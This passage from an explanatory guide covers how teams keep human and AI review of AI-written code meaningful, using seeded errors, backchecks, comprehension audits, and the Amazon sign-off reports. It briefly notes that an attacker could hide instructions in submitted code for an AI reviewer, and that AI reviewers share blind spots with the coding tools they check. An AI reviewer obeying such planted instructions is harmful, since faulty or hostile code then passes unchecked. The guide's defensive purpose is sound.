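The 70 per cent figure is an assumption until the team tests it. Four seeded errors a week come to 52 in a quarter. If reviewers catch 36 of them, the measured detection rate is 69 per cent, with a 95 per cent range of 56 to 80. This is precise enough to show that the team is missing a good share of faults, but managers can learn little from it about individuals. Each reviewer meets only about five seeded errors a quarter, and someone who catches all five might still be missing nearly half of such errors in the long run. Managers should therefore use the results to improve the team's reviewing, not to rank its members.

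The team can base its seeded errors on faults that have reached customers, and set the release system to block any change that contains a seeded error, even if a reviewer approves it. In a backcheck, a second person reviews the same change without seeing the first reviewer's comments, and the two then compare what they found.

Once a quarter, somebody who doesn't report to the team's manager should spend a day checking how well the safeguards are working. The reviewer could be an engineer from another department, as long as the manager doesn't choose the person or the changes to examine. The outsider should pick ten high-risk changes at random, check that the required reviews took place and ask the people who did them what they looked at. If a fifth of the reviews were empty, a sample of ten would include at least one empty review 89 per cent of the time. The outsider should also examine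 ten changes the team classified as low-risk to see whether that classification was correct.

### Rotating reviewers and flagging runs of approvals

Yu and colleagues found that people approved more of AI agents' code as they reviewed more of it. They suggest that teams rotate reviewers and look again at the work of anyone who approves many changes in a row, but they did not test either idea.

Rotating reviewers would spread out exposure to AI-written code if a few people did most of the reviewing, but the ten people in the invented team already share the work equally, at about 11 reviews a week each. Rotation could still keep the same author and reviewer from growing lax together, as the Bedford pilots did. But reviewers who rotate know each part of the software less well. About 30 per cent of the developers whom Newman and colleagues asked had coped with the load by narrowing the range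 of code they reviewed, and they ranked this among the more helpful ways to manage their attention. The team could get some of both benefits by leaving high-risk reviews to people who know that code and rotating the backchecks.

A long run of approvals is weaker evidence of careless reviewing than it looks. If 5 per cent of changes are faulty and a careful reviewer catches 70 per cent of those, that reviewer objects to only 3.5 per cent of changes and has a 49 per cent chance of approving any given 20 in a row. The chance falls to 5 per cent only after 84 approvals, or about eight weeks of work. Real reviewers also object to lesser problems, so a team should set its threshold for concern from its own records. In Yu's data, only five of the 400 reviewers approved everything they saw.

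A reviewer approving many changes in a row is a reason to recheck a few of them, but not to reprimand the reviewer. If managers criticise long runs of approvals, reviewers can break them up with trivial objections, such as to the name of a variable.

### Smaller changes and authors who review first

The developers surveyed by Newman and colleagues chose reviewing their own work before submitting it more often than any other measure that did not involve AI review. Some 27 per cent placed it among the two most helpful measures, and 41 per cent had done it or seen it done. Giving reviewers more context about the purpose of a change came close behind, at 26 per cent. Only 11 per cent chose blocking changes above a certain size or complexity, but only 18 per cent had experience of it. Relative to how many developers had experience of each measure, size limits were about as popular as self-review.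 These figures are opinions, and the researchers did not test whether any of the measures caught more faults.

About 31 per cent of reviewers said that at least half the time they found problems the author should have caught, and self-review addresses this. But it also takes authors' time. Ten minutes of self-review on each of 300 changes a week adds up to 50 hours, nearly as much as the team's whole review budget. Reviewers may also check less carefully if they assume the author has already been careful, so the team should compare how many seeded errors reviewers catch before and after it introduces the rule. One engineering manager in the study told his staff to run an AI review before submitting anything, then ran the same review himself to see whether they had done it.

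A limit on the size of each change helps keep reviews to the assumed 30 minutes. The team could send back any change that a reviewer can't finish in that time, except for mechanical edits such as renaming a function throughout the code. When a feature is split into several changes, one reviewer should read the plan for the whole feature before they arrive. The program that sorts changes by risk also needs to treat them as a group, or an author could divide a risky change into several that look harmless.

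### Senior sign-off and the Amazon reports

In March 2026, The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* reported, citing the Financial Times, that after a series of outages Amazon had begun requiring junior and mid-level engineers to get a senior colleague's approval for every AI-assisted change. It quoted an internal briefing that linked a "trend of incidents" to such changes.

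Amazon denied this. It told Fortune (2026) that junior and mid-level engineers did not need senior approval, that only one of the incidents was related to AI, and that none involved AI-written code. Amazon also said publicly that the Financial Times had corrected some of its initial claims, and that the cause of the one incident was "unrelated to AI". But a later Fortune report (2026) quotes Amazon blaming an engineer who followed "inaccurate advice that an agent inferred from an outdated internal wiki". Both explanations can be true only if following an AI tool's bad advice counts purely as human error. Fortune also notes, citing the Financial Times, that someone deleted the briefing's reference to AI-assisted changes before the meeting.

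Other reports describe a broader rule. NDTV, citing Business Insider, reported that Amazon began a 90-day "code safety reset" covering 335 critical systems, during which engineers had to get two reviews and document their changes before deployment. In this account, the extra review depends on which system a change affects, much as it does with the invented team's list of high-risk code. In a separate statement about an interruption at its cloud business, Amazon said it had added compulsory peer review for access to live systems. None of these reports gives results, so even if Amazon did require senior sign-off, the case is no evidence that it works.

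Requiring senior reviewers to approve every change would quickly exhaust them. If two of the team's ten reviewers are senior, approving all 300 changes would take each of them 75 hours a week. Even the 60 high-risk changes would take 15 hours each. With six hours each, the two can properly examine 24 changes a week between them, so the team has to reserve their time for the most dangerous ones. Senior engineers may already be doing more of the work of correcting AI output. Fortune (2026) cites a July 2025 survey by Fastly, a cloud services company, in which nearly 30 per cent of senior engineers said that correcting AI output took up most of the time AI had saved them, compared with 17 per cent of junior engineers.

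### AI reviewers as second checkers

An AI reviewer can read all 300 changes, including the 192 that no person will see. As with any second checker, its value depends on how many faults it catches that the author and the coding tool missed. It may catch few of these if it tends to miss the same kinds of fault as the tool that wrote the code.

Language models tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had picked at random among three wrong options. Models from the same company shared more errors, but the most accurate models made similar errors even when different companies had built them. Using an AI reviewer from another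 supplier should therefore help somewhat, but a team can't assume that the two models' errors are independent. The test questions were multiple choice, so the 60 per cent is not an estimate of how often an AI reviewer will miss a fault in AI-written code.

People also make the same mistakes as each other. Knight and Leveson (1986) had 27 programmers separately write a program to the same specification, then ran a million tests on each version. The programs failed on the same tests far more often than they would have if their faults had been independent. Some parts of a problem are harder than others, and any person or tool is more likely to get those parts wrong.

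The invented team can measure the overlap by collecting faults that its coding tool wrote and the author missed, then counting how many the AI reviewer finds. Suppose the reviewer catches 60 per cent of a general set of planted faults but misses nearly all the missing time limits, because it was trained on the same sort of code as the coding tool. A manager who looked only at the general score would expect about five of the twelve faulty changes to get past the reviewer, but almost all twelve would.

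In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 54 per cent of developers said that AI review comments missed some important issues at least half the time. Running several AI reviews on the same change was one of the more highly rated remedies, though some interviewees said the extra reviews sometimes found the same problems again.

People who see another checker's marks first may look less carefully at the unmarked parts, so on high-risk changes the system should hide the AI reviewer's comments until the human reviewer has recorded their own. The team should state plainly in its review standard that most low-risk changes are checked only by AI. An attacker who can submit code could also hide instructions in it for the AI reviewer, which is another reason to have people review high-risk changes.

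### Comprehension audits

A reviewer can ask the author about puzzling code, but this doesn't help if the author doesn't understand it either. About a quarter of the developers surveyed by Newman and colleagues said that at least half the time, they reviewed changes whose authors could not explain or justify them. Bodkin and colleagues propose *comprehension audits*, in which the people responsible for a piece of work must explain it to an auditor without help from AI. They designed these audits for companies that build the most advanced AI models, where AI now does much of the research.

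The auditor first picks a substantial piece of work, such as an experiment or a change to how a model is trained. It may consist of many pull requests or hundreds of simultaneous runs by AI agents. The auditor can choose at random or in response to warning signs, such as a drop in human review. The auditor studies the work and its records before telling anyone about the audit, then gives the people responsible too little notice to catch up on what they don't know.

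The meeting resembles a thesis defence and lasts up to about 90 minutes. Staff may use AI tools to find and display material, but not to analyse it or produce answers. For each important aspect of the work, at least one person must be able to explain its design, what the code does, how it can fail and why the team made its choices. Nobody has to explain why a trained model behaves as it does, because researchers in the field don't know. The auditor judges what people understood when they approved the work, so anyone who has studied it since should say so.

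The result is a pass, a conditional pass with a deadline for filling the gaps, or a failure. After a failure, the company has to stop releasing anything that depends on the work, even for internal use, until an auditor confirms that staff understand it. After repeated failures, the unit's authority to release anything would be suspended and it would have to withdraw earlier releases. Staff can appeal to a review board, but the restrictions stay in place during the appeal. Bodkin and colleagues want no individual to suffer for a failure, because people who fear for their jobs will bluff.

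No company has tried this yet. The proposed trial would have 22 audits, enough for a 90 per cent chance of finding at least one failure if a tenth of the work would fail. Two auditors would work on it full-time for about three months, or roughly 1,000 hours in total, and staff would spend another 150 hours on it. Each audit would take about 45 hours of auditors' time, three-quarters of the time the invented team spends on reviewing in a week. The trial would not halt any work, so it could show how much time the audits take and whether two auditors agree, but not how a company behaves when a failure would delay a launch. Finding no failures could mean that staff understood their work or that the audit was too easy.

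Bodkin and colleagues also expect staff to study their work more closely if they know it may be audited. They cite Mosier's research, although telling pilots they would be held accountable made no significant difference. The power to halt a release may be a stronger incentive, but it also gives managers a reason to press auditors for a pass. Understanding is a limited safeguard because people can explain a design fluently and still be wrong about whether it is safe. Under the proposed grading rules, errors of scientific judgement do not count as failures.

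An ordinary team could try a small version, although Bodkin and colleagues leave that for later research. Once a month, a colleague could choose a recent high-risk change, spend an hour reading it and question its author and reviewer for half an hour. This would take two and a half hours of staff time across the three people. If neither the author nor the reviewer could explain what happens when the code fails, the team would hold back further changes to that part of the software until one of them could.

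### A team of three

A team of three with the same habits has 18 hours for 90 pull requests. Reviewing the 18 high-risk changes takes nine hours and reviewing a sample of 14 from the other 72 takes seven, which leaves two hours for testing. The proportions are the same as for the larger team, but finding faults takes longer. In a week, the smaller team has about a 41 per cent chance of finding a fault that affects 5 per cent of low-risk changes, compared with 84 per cent for the larger team. It takes four weeks to reach 88 per cent.

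Independence is a bigger problem. When one of the three is away, the other two review each other's work, and when two are away, nobody can review the remaining person's work. High-risk changes then have to wait unless the team has arranged to swap reviews with another team or pay an outside engineer for a few hours. An outsider should also plant the seeded errors, since a team member who plants them can't be tested on them and the other two will soon recognise that person's style.

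A team this small should put more of its effort into safeguards that take no reviewing time once they are in place. It can write automated tests, release each change to a few customers first, and make sure it can undo any release within minutes.

### Work other than code

Lawyers, consultants and analysts who use AI tools can follow the same steps, but they have no automatic tests and often can't take their work back. A software team can review a low-risk change after releasing it and undo it if necessary. But once a court has received a brief or a client has acted on a report, a correction may come too late, so reviewers have to check the document before it is sent.

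Reviewers should check individual claims rather than the document as a whole. Suppose a consultant's report has 80 references. Confirming that a source exists takes about three minutes, so checking all 80 takes four hours. The team should check them all because one invented source discredits the whole report. Reading a source to see whether it supports the claim takes perhaps 15 minutes, so a reviewer might do that for a random 20, in five hours. If four of the 80 claims lack support, the sample has a 69 per cent chance of including at least one. When it does, somebody should read the other 60 sources before the report goes out. A reviewer should treat the figures behind the main recommendation like high-risk code and check every one against the original data.

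Anyone who writes a document with an AI tool should be able to defend its argument without the tool, as they would have to in a comprehension audit. For example, a partner in a law firm can ask a junior colleague what a cited case decided and why it applies. Someone who has only read the tool's summary will usually struggle to explain why the case applies.

### Signs that a safeguard has become a formality

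Each of the following signs can have an innocent cause, so a manager should investigate before tightening the rules. Fast approvals may mean the changes were tiny, and a month without objections may mean the work was good.

| Sign | What to do |
|---|---|
| Reviewers approve changes faster than anyone could read them | Backcheck ten of those changes, and if they contain faults, reduce the load before retraining anyone |
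| Reviewers raise no serious objection for weeks | Plant errors copied from real faults and see who notices |
| Reviewers catch the seeded errors but customers keep finding faults | Replace the seeded errors, which reviewers have probably learned to recognise |
| The share of changes classed as low-risk keeps growing | Have an outsider sort a random sample again, and close any loophole in the rule |
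| The team skips its sample whenever it is busy | Merge fewer changes in busy weeks, or agree on a smaller sample openly |
| People use the emergency override every week | Find out what they need it for, then change the rule or add reviewers |
| Authors leave most AI comments unanswered | Turn off the kinds of comment that are usually wrong, and require replies to the serious ones |
| Each audit repeats the last one's findings | Give each finding an owner with the power to change the software or the staffing |

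Unanswered comments are already common. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 45 per cent of developers said that at least half the time, authors did not engage with AI-generated comments. If most comments are trivial, ignoring them is sensible, but authors who get used to doing so may also ignore an important one.

Sometimes a team should abolish a check. If reviewers have missed most of the seeded errors for two quarters, and neither a lighter load nor better instructions has helped, their time would be more useful elsewhere. The team should record why it dropped the check and keep counting the faults it was meant to catch, because people may end up less careful than they were before the check existed. This happened in the hospital units that stopped monitoring hand washing.
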